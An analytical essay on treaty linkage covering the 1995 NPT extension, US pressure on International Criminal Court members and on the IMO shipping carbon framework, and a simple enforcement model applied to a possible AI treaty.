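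## The Middle East resolution and the permanent extension of the nuclear treaty

The deal the Arab states made in 1995 had much weaker terms than the one that paid Russia in stages to close its CFC plants. They did not force a vote on making the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, and in return three nuclear powers sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East without nuclear weapons. The treaty became permanent the day the resolution was adopted. Israel, the state the Arab governments were most worried about, is still outside the treaty and has never agreed to give up its weapons.

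### The bargain of 1968

The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear material. In return they get help with civilian nuclear technology, such as power reactors and medical isotopes, and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

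The treaty's trade of civilian nuclear help for a promise not to build weapons is a substantive link, since a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Suppliers can enforce the trade by refusing fuel or equipment to a country that keeps inspectors out, which is partly why some people see the treaty as a model for sharing AI. The nuclear powers' promise to disarm, however, has no deadline, inspectors or penalty.

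States without nuclear weapons had one source of leverage over the five nuclear-weapon states, because the treaty could expire. Under its terms, a majority of members would decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Most lawyers thought that if members chose a single fixed period, the treaty would end when that period did.

### Who wanted what in 1995

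The treaty had 178 members when the extension conference opened in New York in April 1995, and 175 took part. In the opening debate, 116 governments spoke. *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), an account by Acronym, a disarmament institute that followed the talks, sorted these governments by what they wanted.

| Position in the opening debate | Governments |
|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | 79 |
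| A series of fixed periods | 5 |
| Another 25 years, then the same choice again | 2 |
| One fixed period | 1 |
| No indefinite extension while Israel stayed outside | 7 |
| Other opposition to indefinite extension | 3 |
| No clear preference | 19 |

The United States, Russia and their allies wanted the treaty to become permanent without conditions. Some supporters argued that suppliers would stop sharing civilian technology if the treaty's future were in doubt. Others, including Australia and Ireland, thought the nuclear powers were more likely to disarm under a permanent treaty.

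Malaysia's ambassador opposed indefinite extension, calling it a carte blanche for the nuclear powers, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). Malaysia, Indonesia and nine other states proposed extending the treaty for 25-year periods, each following automatically unless a majority of members stopped it. This would have kept the treaty in force while still letting members threaten to end it.

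The Arab governments made Israel their single priority. Egypt had threatened for months to withhold its support unless Israel signed the treaty, according to JTA's *Israel applauds U.N. decision to extend nuclear NPT forever*. Libya and Syria refused any extension unless Israel joined.

Canada collected signatures for a one-sentence resolution making the treaty permanent. It needed 90, a majority of the members, and was still short in the third week. By the deadline 103 states had sponsored the resolution, and eight more joined later. The supporters could therefore have called a vote and would probably have won.

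Delegates avoided a vote partly because they could not agree on how to hold one. Malaysia wanted a secret ballot, and its ambassador said afterwards that this would have changed the outcome. That seems unlikely, because at least 22 of the 111 sponsors, or one in five, would have had to break their word, and every other state would have had to vote no, including South Africa, which supported permanent extension but did not sponsor it. Still, Germany seems to have lost about one in five of its pledges in the secret ballot of 2026, so supporters of permanent extension had some reason to be nervous.

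Supporters of permanent extension also needed the losing side to keep complying. A treaty that most members had forced on the rest would have had less authority with the governments whose restraint mattered.

### The price of avoiding a vote

South Africa, which had built and then dismantled nuclear weapons, proposed a compromise. It backed a permanent extension but asked for more demanding reviews and a list of principles that members could use to judge one another's conduct. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, negotiated the details with about 25 governments. Indonesia, which had argued unsuccessfully for fixed periods, got the extension decision to refer to the texts on reviews and principles, so that no one could later treat the decision as standing alone.

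The members agreed to hold a review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings in between. Their principles set a target date for only one goal, which was to finish negotiating a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996. The third decision made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent.

This did not satisfy the Arab states. They had drafted a resolution that called on Israel by name to join the treaty, and on all members to work for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States had reportedly promised Israel that it would not be singled out. American negotiators offered to name every country in the region that had not joined, but Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates objected to being listed with Israel because they had no nuclear facilities.

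With two or three days left, the Arab states asked Dhanapala to take over. His compromise was a milder text with more important sponsors. It called on all states in the region "without exception" to join the treaty but did not name Israel. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which keep the treaty's official documents, put it forward as their own. On 11 May the conference adopted the three decisions and then the Middle East resolution, all without a vote.

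People disagreed from the start about whether the resolution was part of the deal. Acronym judged that it was not formally in the package, although the Arab states clearly wanted the resolution and the package adopted at the same time. Egypt's ambassador said the same day that all four texts were a package. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, conclude that the members had to deal with the Middle East to extend the treaty without a vote. In 2010 the members agreed that the resolution was an essential element of the basis for that extension (United Nations, 2015).

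A majority for permanent extension existed anyway, so the resolution helped only to get it adopted without a vote. The resolution did not win the Arab states over. After the decision, Egypt, Syria, Lebanon, Iraq and Libya all spoke against the extension, and Iraq complained of a "tyranny of the majority", according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 18th Meeting* (1995). The sponsors got those governments' silence while Dhanapala brought down the gavel, which was worth something, but much less than the extension itself.

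The sponsors also promised something they did not control, whereas Nixon did control Okinawa in his textile deal. A Middle East free of nuclear weapons depended on Israel, which was not a member of the treaty and attended the conference only as an observer. The timing was also bad for the Arab states. The nuclear powers immediately got a permanent extension that they could not lose, while the Arab states got a resolution about the future and gave up the treaty's expiry date, their best means of insisting that the resolution be carried out.

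### The promise returns at every review

After 1995, members could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire, but they could still refuse to agree at the review conferences, where by custom they adopt final documents only by consensus. Any one of the 191 members can therefore block a document.

| Review | Agreed final document | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yes | Members agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament |
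| 2005 | No | Several disputes, including over the commitments made in 2000 |
| 2010 | Yes | An American deal with Egypt on the Middle East |
| 2015 | No | A proposed conference on the Middle East |
| 2022 | No | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | No | A sentence about Iran |

In 2010 the United States and Egypt privately settled the Middle East question, which made a consensus document possible, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016). Global Issues' *U.N. Nuke Meet Ends with Good Intentions and Empty Promises* (2010) reported that the members called for a regional conference in 2012 on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction and for a facilitator to organise it. In effect, Washington made a second promise because the earlier resolution had not been carried out. The deal also allowed members to agree on 22 disarmament actions,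 so the linkage helped to produce agreement that year.

Israel had no part in the deal and said it would ignore it, calling the document "deeply flawed and hypocritical", according to The Independent's *Iran outflanks Israel in the dark arts of nuclear diplomacy*. It was willing to discuss nuclear weapons only together with every other threat in the region, and to consider joining the treaty only once it was at peace with the Arab states and Iran. Diplomats did a good deal of preparatory work, according to The National Interest's *A Missed Nonproliferation Opportunity*, but in November 2012 the United States announced that the conference would not take place that year, and it was never held.

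At the 2015 review, the draft final document called for the UN Secretary-General to convene the conference by March 2016. The United States objected to what it called an arbitrary deadline and blocked the document, so the dispute over the 1995 promise left the review without an agreed outcome. The Arab states then took their demand to the General Assembly, where a majority vote is enough. Since 2019 the UN has held annual sessions on a Middle East zone, without Israel or the United States. These sessions probably took some pressure off the next review.

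The 2022 review failed instead because Russia objected to references to the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

The 2026 review opened two months after Israel and the United States attacked Iran. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut the draft from 13 pages to eight and dropped paragraphs on North Korea and on safety at Zaporizhzhia, apparently because Russia objected to them. He kept a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on it, according to diplomats whom Flatoff and Kimball interviewed. Iran rejected it and objected to Do's removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites, which the IAEA had been inspecting. Do announced on 22 May that there was no consensus. According to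 a commentary in Iran Daily, he then asked for a procedural decision on strengthening the reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

### What the linkage cost

One could blame the 1995 bargain for this record of deadlock. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the last three reviews deadlocked over a single regional issue and argues that reviews should not focus on such issues. The Middle East resolution is the clearest example of members bringing a regional issue into the reviews.

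Only the 2015 failure follows directly from the resolution. The war in Ukraine had nothing to do with it, and even without it the United States and Iran would have fought over the 2026 text. Arab governments would also have kept raising Israel's weapons, since they objected to them before the resolution existed. But the resolution gave them stronger standing to do so. Because the members agreed in 2010 that it remains valid until its goals are achieved, an Arab government that raises it is asking them to keep a commitment, and nobody can rule it off the subject.

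The regional disputes may also hide a wider disagreement. Elbahtimy, in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, writes that the clashes of 2015 and 2022 masked disappointment with weak drafts. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the nuclear powers' reluctance to talk seriously about disarmament. In 2026 the five nuclear powers, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. If they had accepted those commitments, other members might have pressed Iran and the United States harder to settle.

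### What permanence has been worth

The case for the bargain is that the treaty has lasted and grown. Its new members since 1995 include Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates, the three Arab states that had refused to be named beside Israel. No Arab state has left, although none has received what the resolution called for. The commitment looks very strong if judged by durability, since it has survived this broken promise for three decades.

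The linkage probably explains little of that strength. States without nuclear weapons stay mainly because the treaty keeps their neighbours from building them. Egypt would gain nothing by leaving if its exit encouraged Saudi Arabia or Iran to arm. The governments that threatened to let the treaty expire would have been among the first to suffer, so their threat was weaker than it looked. Malaysia wanted 25-year periods that renewed automatically unless a majority objected. The first would have come up for renewal in 2020, and the treaty would probably have survived that as well. Permanent extension did remove the risk that a war or a quarrel in a renewal year would turn a majority against renewal.

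The permanent extension did not remove each member's right to withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea used it. North Korea had announced its withdrawal in 1993, after the IAEA asked to inspect suspicious sites, and then suspended it. In 1994 the United States offered two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year if North Korea froze its plutonium programme and stayed in the treaty. This was a side payment for continued membership, and it mostly worked for eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The payments delayed its exit, and the freeze ended within weeks of the last shipment. It is hard to call this a simple failure of payments, since they stopped because North Korea was apparently already cheating.

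Iran could be the next to leave the treaty. Its parliament has sought urgent consideration of a withdrawal bill, although Russia and China do not support the move (Мельникова, *Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему*, 2026). In September a senior security official said the decision would depend on Washington's behaviour (Xinhua, *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026). On 23 November the foreign ministry said there was still no decision (RT, *МИД Ирана*, 2026). Iran joined long before 1995, and its grievance is the war, so the resolution has little to do with whether it stays.

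### Old duties and new measures

A failed review leaves every existing duty in place. Members must still refrain from building weapons and admit inspectors, and the nuclear powers must still negotiate on disarmament. A former American official argues in New Paradigms Forum's *The 2015 NPT Review Conference and the Nonproliferation Regime* that the success or failure of a review corresponds to nothing important in the real world. The record partly supports him. Members complied about as much after the failed reviews of 2005 and 2015 as they had before, and the successful review of 2010 did not produce the conference it called for.

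He is too dismissive, though, because members also use the reviews to adopt new measures, and the deadlock does harm by blocking them. The 2026 draft would have had the nuclear powers report on their arsenals and answer questions in person at the next review, which many governments had wanted for years. It failed because of a sentence about Iran. The nuclear treaty has no equivalent of the ozone treaty's binding adjustments, and its members last agreed on new steps in 2010. The next review is due in 2031.

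## Threats used against treaties: the criminal court and shipping emissions

A government that opposes a treaty can use linkage to weaken it by threatening the states that support it. The United States has done this at least twice. After the International Criminal Court opened in 2002, Washington cut aid to members of the court that would not promise to protect Americans from it. In 2025 it threatened tariffs, visa limits and port fees against governments that backed a charge on ships' emissions. The court kept gaining members throughout the American campaign, but governments have still not adopted the shipping charge.

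### The laws behind the immunity agreements

The court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In 1998, 120 countries adopted its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, but the United States voted against it. It mainly feared that prosecutors would charge American soldiers over what it considered a legitimate use of force, or civilians for carrying out American foreign policy. Staying out did not remove this risk, because the court can try a non-member's citizens for crimes committed on a member's territory.

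From 2002 the Bush administration therefore asked governments everywhere to sign "Article 98 agreements", in which each side promised not to hand the other's citizens to the court without consent. The name comes from a clause of the Rome Statute that bars the court from requesting a surrender that would make a state break certain other international agreements. Supporters compared the Article 98 agreements to those that routinely protect American soldiers abroad from foreign courts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Article 98 Agreements and Sanctions on U.S. Foreign Aid to Latin America* (2007). Critics accused Washington of blackmailing poor countries.

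Congress passed two laws to back the request. The *American Servicemembers' Protection Act of 2002* banned military aid to members of the court that had not signed an agreement, and the administration began cutting that aid on 1 July 2003. The Nethercutt Amendment, attached to the 2005 budget, extended the ban to some economic aid for the same governments. The president could waive both bans. Both exempted NATO members and other major allies, so they did not apply to most of the court's richest supporters.

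The ban on military aid was somewhat related to the court, because such aid can bring American soldiers into a country that might surrender them to it. Cutting money for economic and legal reform was closer to a purely tactical link.

### Who signed and who refused

In May 2005, Angola became the 100th country to sign an agreement. That total overstates what the United States gained, because it includes countries that had never joined the court and had no general duty to surrender anyone to it. The evidence is clearer for Latin America and the Caribbean, where the Congressional Research Service recorded every country's position in March 2007.

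| Members of the court in the region | Number |
|---|---|
| Immunity agreement in force | 9 |
| No agreement in force, aid cut | 12 |
| No agreement, but exempt as a major ally (Argentina) | 1 |

Seven of the 12 countries that lost aid were in South America: Venezuela, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay. The others were Mexico, Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago, Barbados, and St Vincent and the Grenadines. Bolivia had signed an agreement but not ratified it. Mexico joined the court in October 2005 knowing that it would lose aid, and a government spokesman said it would support the court "whatever the cost".

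The 12 countries lost fairly little military aid. In the 2005 budget year they lost $1.9 million in military training and about $4.4 million in grants for equipment, a combined average of roughly $500,000 each. They had more economic aid at risk. In 2004, before the Nethercutt Amendment, the countries it later affected received at least $42.6 million from the fund it restricted, including $11.4 million for Mexico and $10.5 million for Ecuador. The ban covered only aid to governments, so some of that money could still reach other organisations.

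Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, used the campaign to test whether treaties change what states do. Members may keep a treaty's terms only because the states that joined were already willing to, in which case the treaty merely screens states, or because membership changes how they later act, in which case it constrains them. The two are usually hard to tell apart, but here the United States made the same request of members and non-members after the members had committed themselves.

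Kelley compared the governments that signed with those that refused and examined the reasons they gave. American power and the threat of military sanctions explained some of the signatures, but not the whole pattern. Many governments that refused stressed the moral value of the court, and those with a strong rule of law at home stressed the importance of keeping their commitment. She concluded that treaties constrain states as well as attracting those already inclined to comply.

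A government has good reason to describe its refusal as a matter of principle, and refusing on principle was affordable when the loss was half a million dollars. The European Union (EU) also publicly opposed the American request, so some governments may have been trying to please the EU instead. Even so, money does not easily explain Mexico's decision to join the court. Some governments that did sign seemed embarrassed. Botswana, a member of the court, denied for days that it had signed before admitting it, according to a magazine report that Kelley cites.

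Nooruddin and Payton (2010), in *Dynamics of Influence in International Politics*, found that relative power and dependence on the United States also helped to explain which countries accepted immunity agreements, while alliances and security ties mattered less than earlier writers had believed.

### Why Washington relaxed the penalties

The United States had to carry out its threat against every government that refused, which hurt its own interests. In the 2003 budget year, 771 officers and officials from the 12 countries trained in the United States. The next year only Bolivia, which had a temporary waiver, took part. General Bantz Craddock, who commanded American forces in the region, told the Senate in March 2006 that the United States was losing the chance to build relationships with future leaders. Witnesses at another hearing warned that those countries might turn to China, Russia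 or Venezuela for training. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said that penalising important military partners was "sort of the same as shooting ourselves in the foot".

In October 2006 President George W. Bush waived the training ban for 21 countries, including all of the 12 except Venezuela, and Congress removed that ban from the law later that month. In November he waived the economic ban for 14 countries. None of the 12 had completed an agreement by March 2007, so the United States had given up most of its penalties without getting what it asked for. Congress repealed the rest of the military ban in 2008.

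The governments that did sign remained bound after the penalties ended, so in that respect the threat worked better than many payments. But the court has apparently never asked a member to surrender an American, so nobody knows whether a government would keep its promise if that meant defying the court.

The agreements did not end the dispute between the United States and the court either. In March 2020 the court's appeals judges authorised an investigation into alleged war crimes in Afghanistan, including by American troops (Khan 2020, *Status of the U.S. Bilateral Immunity Agreements under the Rome Statute*). Three months later President Donald Trump ordered sanctions on people associated with the court, and he issued another sanctions order in February 2025 (ICC Forum, *Background Materials*).

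### The plan to charge ships for emissions

Shipping produces about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases. In 2023 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, set a target of net-zero emissions by about 2050. Its Net-Zero Framework would require ships to use steadily cleaner fuel. Ships that fell short would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund to reward cleaner fuels and help developing countries.

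In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved a draft carbon-pricing system for shipping by 63 votes to 16, according to Offshore Energy. Carbon Brief's *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* reports that the American delegation had walked out partway through the talks and that Saudi Arabia called for the vote. Pacific island states had wanted a flat charge on all emissions and already regarded the draft as a compromise.

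The framework was to be an amendment to MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, and the committee still had to adopt it formally that October. Adoption needed two-thirds of the votes cast by members of the relevant part of MARPOL. In April, according to ENGINE's *IMO Net-Zero Framework vote delayed by one year after chaos session* (2025), 89 per cent of those voting had been in favour, so the plan seemed safe.

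### The American case and the American threats

In August 2025, four members of Trump's cabinet explained their objections in the US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*. They called the framework a global carbon tax imposed on Americans by an unaccountable UN body. They argued that it would benefit China by requiring expensive fuels that were not available worldwide, and that it would shut out liquefied natural gas (LNG) and biofuels, in which American industry leads. They also said it would raise consumers' energy, transport and cruise costs and charge even small vessels millions of dollars.

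Some of this is exaggerated. According to *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* (Schonhardt, 2026), the framework would not ban LNG or biofuels, although ships running purely on LNG would eventually have to pay. But the United States had a real interest at stake. It exports gas, and it could not avoid the charge by staying out, because MARPOL's members apply its rules to every ship that enters their ports, whatever flag it flies. Schonhardt also quotes a shipping consultant who thought there were legitimate questions about how a UN body would collect the money.

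The four secretaries warned other governments that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate". A week before the October meeting, three cabinet secretaries threatened visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions on officials. Energy Secretary Chris Wright later said he had spoken with officials in about 20 countries and recruited two cabinet colleagues to make calls too.

*Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure* (Friedman, Bearak and Smialek) reports harsher private pressure, as described by nine diplomats. American officials told an Asian ambassador that his country's sailors would not be allowed ashore in American ports, and told Caribbean diplomats that they could be barred from the United States. *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar warnings to European negotiators.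 The White House and the State Department denied making personal threats but acknowledged working to stop the deal. All the diplomats spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot check the details, but the public statements were themselves threatening.

### The October 2025 vote and the states that changed position

The committee met in London from 14 to 17 October. On the last day Singapore proposed postponing the decision for a year, and Saudi Arabia called a vote on the proposal. The motion passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). Delegates did not vote on the framework itself.

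China, India and Panama, which had backed the draft in April, voted for delay. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea, which had also backed it, abstained. Argentina moved from abstaining to opposing it. The seven April supporters that switched were enough to decide the result.

| | For delay | Against delay |
|---|---|---|
| Actual vote | 57 | 49 |
| If China, India and Panama had voted against delay | 54 | 52 |
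| If Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea had also done so | 54 | 56 |

Defeating the motion would not have saved the framework, however. If all 57 states that wanted delay had then voted against adoption, the 49 that opposed delay would have made up 46 per cent of the votes, far below the two-thirds needed. Some of the 57 might have voted for the framework or abstained, but opponents needed only a little over a third of the votes to block it.

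It is hard to say how many governments changed their position because of the threats. Panama runs one of the world's largest ship registries, so it is unusually exposed to American port fees on ships under its flag. In February 2026 it joined Argentina in sponsoring a Liberian proposal without a direct carbon fee. China later backed the framework again, so its vote for delay was probably not a rejection of the plan.

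Greece had its own reasons to abstain. Proto Thema's *The background on Greece's stance at the IMO* (2025) traces the decision to a meeting between the prime minister and the shipping minister that week. E&E News' *Trump's anti-climate crusade crashes EU's COP30 preparations* attributes the change to pressure from the shipping industry and the United States. Lin (2026), in *Greek government, shipowners still skeptical of IMO's green bunker rules*, reported that the Greek government and some of the country's largest shipowners still opposed the framework in its existing form eight months later. Greece also submitted a joint proposal with Saudi Arabia. Threats alone are unlikely to have produced that much activity, though they may have made it easier for Athens to break with the rest of the EU.

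According to Politis' *EU Rift at IMO as Cyprus and Greece Abstain*, Cyprus said that abstaining left time to build a broader consensus and that rules adopted by a very narrow margin would have been hard to apply. This may be an excuse, but a narrow vote did carry that risk.

Shipping researchers at University College London judged that American and Saudi pressure was central but that the full explanation was hard to untangle, according to India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*. They noted that many of the governments that had resisted adoption returned the following week to negotiate how the rules should work. One would expect this if those governments had given way on the vote without changing their minds about the policy.

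### The weaker text of December 2026

The delay gave opponents a year to lobby against the framework. By February 2026 the State Department had drafted a cable, which Schonhardt saw, urging dozens of countries to end consideration of it. The accompanying position paper ruled out any "financial penalty, carbon tax or multilateral fund". The framework still survived a round of talks in September largely intact, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026).

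It did not survive the next round. The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December and spent the day set aside for the postponed adoption session continuing ordinary talks. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported that, in a working group before the meeting, several delegations had argued that the relevant part of MARPOL could not include mandatory payments at all.

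The committee instead approved an outline for a new text. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces the framework's two levels of emission limits with one, which would split in two at an unspecified later date. It contains no new targets. Companies could invest in clean shipping projects, possibly for profit, instead of paying into the fund, as a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq had suggested. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

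Most countries still backed the main design, including the fund, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity would have complicated later work on guidelines and certification (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). His concern is reasonable, since a charge on ships is hard to collect if major trading states refuse to cooperate. But putting unity first also lets a determined minority keep weakening the text without winning another vote. Talks resume in April 2027 on the new outline, not the framework approved in 2025.

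### Stopping a treaty and undoing one

Timing explains much of the difference in results. The Rome Statute was already in force, so a member could ignore Washington and remain a member. To weaken the court, the United States had to persuade governments one at a time to sign new agreements, each of which protected only Americans. The shipping framework was still a draft, so its opponents needed only one majority vote, and a government could help them by agreeing to wait.

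Membership also gave governments a reason to refuse. Kelley found that states with a strong rule of law pointed to the commitment they had already made to the court. Governments could not point to the April 2025 approval in the same way, because it created no legal duty.

The dispute over how MARPOL amendments take effect also concerns which side benefits when a government does nothing. Under the usual procedure, tacit acceptance, an adopted amendment binds members unless enough of them object by a deadline. *The Trump Administration's Pushback Against a Global Shipping Carbon Levy*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, reports that the United States wanted members to have to accept the framework explicitly, which would have given it time to lobby them not to. Inaction would then have helped Washington, which under tacit acceptance would have had to persuade each government to object, much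 as it had to persuade each member of the court to sign.

Timing is only part of the explanation. The threats of 2025 were much larger, since losing port access or facing new tariffs could cost a trading country far more than half a million dollars in training. They also reached European allies, which the aid laws had exempted. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers sided with the United States, as did shipowners with their own objections to the charge. Even if the shipping framework had already been in force, it would probably have been harder to defend than the court.

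The threats of 2025 were not unusually persuasive either. Only 49 states voted against delay in October, so at least 14 of the 63 states that had supported the framework in April, or about one in five, did not defend it. The American threat before the 2017 Jerusalem vote coincided with the loss of nearly one in six supporters, but that resolution had more votes than it needed. The shipping framework needed a two-thirds majority and could not pass after a similar loss.

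An AI treaty would be most exposed to such threats between the publication of its draft and its adoption. For shipping, this period lasted six months, because MARPOL requires at least that long between circulating an amendment and considering it. A shorter period would leave less time for pressure, but also less time for parliaments and companies to study the draft.

Threats are also easiest on the country making them when they work, because it doesn't have to carry them out. The United States never had to close its ports to ships from countries that supported the shipping framework, because the vote never took place. It did have to cut aid to members of the criminal court, as it had threatened, and it began restoring that aid about three years later.

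## Do linked treaties last longer? A model and the record of military alliances

Governments can also use threats to hold a treaty together. If they link two agreements so that breaking either one ends both, a government tempted to cheat on one risks losing the other too. Economists have worked out when this helps. Political scientists have looked for the effect in military alliances, because records of them go back two centuries.

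### When keeping an agreement pays

Suppose two governments have an agreement, and if either cheats, the other stops cooperating for good. The cheater makes a one-time gain, because its partner is still keeping its word, and then loses the yearly gains from cooperation. The agreement holds if those lost gains are worth at least as much as the one-time gain.

The value of the lost gains depends on the discount factor, which is the fraction of its value that a gain keeps when it is a year away. With a discount factor of 0.8, a gain of 1 counts as 0.8 if it comes next year, 0.64 the year after and 0.51 the year after that. The whole series adds up to 4. If d is the discount factor, the condition is:

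one-time gain from cheating ≤ d ÷ (1 − d) × yearly gain from cooperation

Nuno Limão applied this condition to trade and environmental policy. In his *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (2002), the discount factor combines impatience with the chance that the relationship will continue. A government that values next year at 95 per cent of this year, and sees an 84 per cent chance that the relationship will last until then, has a discount factor of about 0.8.

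The table uses that figure for an AI accord and a trade accord, with invented gains.

| Agreement | Yearly gain | Value of future gains | One-time gain from cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accord alone | 2 | 8 | 10 | Fails |
| Trade accord alone | 2 | 8 | 4 | Holds |
| Both, linked | 4 | 16 | 14 | Holds |

A government that cheats on one of the linked accords will lose both, so it may as well cheat on both and gain 14. The trade accord has 4 to spare and the AI accord is 2 short, so together they hold with 2 to spare. This is enforcement linkage in Maggi's classification.

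The other government also has to be willing to carry out the punishment. If its partner broke the AI accord, it would lose 2 a year too by ending the trade accord, so it might keep trading. The United States had this problem when it cut military training for members of the criminal court and then waived the penalty. Limão accepts that governments may not follow through on such a threat, but thinks this would weaken separate agreements about as much as linked ones.

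### How one failing accord can bring down another

If the yearly gain from the trade accord falls to 1.4, perhaps because one government has found another supplier, the linked pair is worth 13.6 in future gains, against 14 from cheating, so both accords collapse. On its own, the trade accord would have survived, with future gains of 5.6 against 4 from cheating. It needs a yearly gain of only 1 to survive alone, but 1.5 to sustain both accords. Between those two values, linkage destroys a trade accord that would otherwise have survived.

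Impatience has the same effect.

| Discount factor | AI accord alone | Trade accord alone | Linked pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 0.80 | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| 0.75 | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| 0.65 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Linkage saves the AI accord only when the weight a government puts on later gains is in a fairly narrow range, from about 0.78 to 0.83. A government that expects AI to change the balance of power within a few years would probably put less weight on later gains and could fall below that range.

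The risk may still be worth taking. While the pair holds, linkage adds an AI accord worth 2 a year. When it collapses, the extra loss is a trade accord worth 1.4 a year, because the AI accord would have failed anyway. The governments could also agree in advance to separate the accords if trade became less valuable, but a government planning to cheat on AI would then have a reason to claim that trade had become less valuable.

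Susanne Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* (1997) models governments that bargain both domestically and internationally, and shows that a breakdown of cooperation at either level can trigger a breakdown at the other.

Governments sometimes limit how far a breach on one issue affects cooperation on others. When the European Union broke trade rules on bananas, the World Trade Organization authorised Ecuador to ignore some of its duties to protect European intellectual property. The authorised retaliation extended to a second subject, but the two sides did not lose the whole agreement, whereas the governments in the example would.

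### When linkage adds enforcement and when it only moves it

The idea that spare enforcement power in one area can support cooperation in another comes from research on companies. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed in 1990 that firms competing in several markets can use the threat of a price war in one to keep prices high in another. Limão applied the idea to countries, with trade and pollution policy in place of the markets.

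In Limão's model, governments can choose how far to cut tariffs and how heavily to tax pollution. Jointly, they never do worse with linkage than without it, because any policies that hold under separate punishments also hold when a government that cheats faces both. The linked pair in the example collapsed because its terms were fixed, whereas Limão's governments would have loosened the AI limits until the pair held again.

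Linkage may still weaken one of the two policies. If the issues are independent, so that a government's choice on one does not change what it gains from the other, linkage only shifts enforcement power between them. Limão found that it then strengthens the weaker agreement at the expense of the one that was easier to enforce. For example, if tariffs start at zero, a very small tariff does almost no harm but makes cheating on trade slightly less tempting. The governments can use the spare enforcement power to support a higher pollution tax, which leaves somewhat less free trade and cleaner air. Experiments by Owen Phillips and Charles Mason, which Limão cites, found the same pattern among players competing in two markets, with cooperation rising in one and falling in the other.

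Linkage creates new enforcement when a government gains less from cheating on both subjects together than the sum of what it would gain from cheating on each alone. If cheating on both accords in the example gained 12 instead of 14, the pair would survive even after the trade gain fell to 1.4, since 13.6 is more than 12. In Limão's model, the joint gain can be smaller in this way when a tariff and a pollution tax apply to the same industry and a higher tariff makes it more worthwhile to keep the tax high. A government that has just raised its tariff then gains less by cutting the tax as well.

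Limão found three conditions for this in his trade model. The pollution must cross borders, governments must care enough about it, and the industries that compete with imports must not have too much political power. He concluded that linkage is unlikely to create enforcement for poor countries that care little about the pollution.

Other models also give mixed results. Limão describes early versions of Josh Ederington's work, which first considered governments that could use either a tariff or a production tax to gain at one another's expense. Linking the two made no difference, because the tariff was more effective for this purpose. When Ederington added cross-border pollution, linkage still made no difference if governments could act only on imports, but it helped if they could act only on exports. Giancarlo Spagnolo, in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*,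 found that linkage can even reduce enforcement power. When success on one subject makes success on the other more valuable, cheating on both is especially tempting, and governments may do better to give the subjects to separate agencies.

Linking two promises in an AI treaty should create enforcement if a government could not profit fully from breaking both at once. Suppose a buyer of advanced chips promises not to train systems above a certain size and not to resell the chips. It cannot use the same chips for a forbidden training run and sell them abroad, so it should gain less from breaking both promises than the sum of what it would gain from breaking each alone. Linking those promises would probably create enforcement, whereas linking a training limit to a fishing quota would only shift enforcement from fishing to AI, and might weaken a fishing agreement that had been working well.

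### Groups that defend a linked deal

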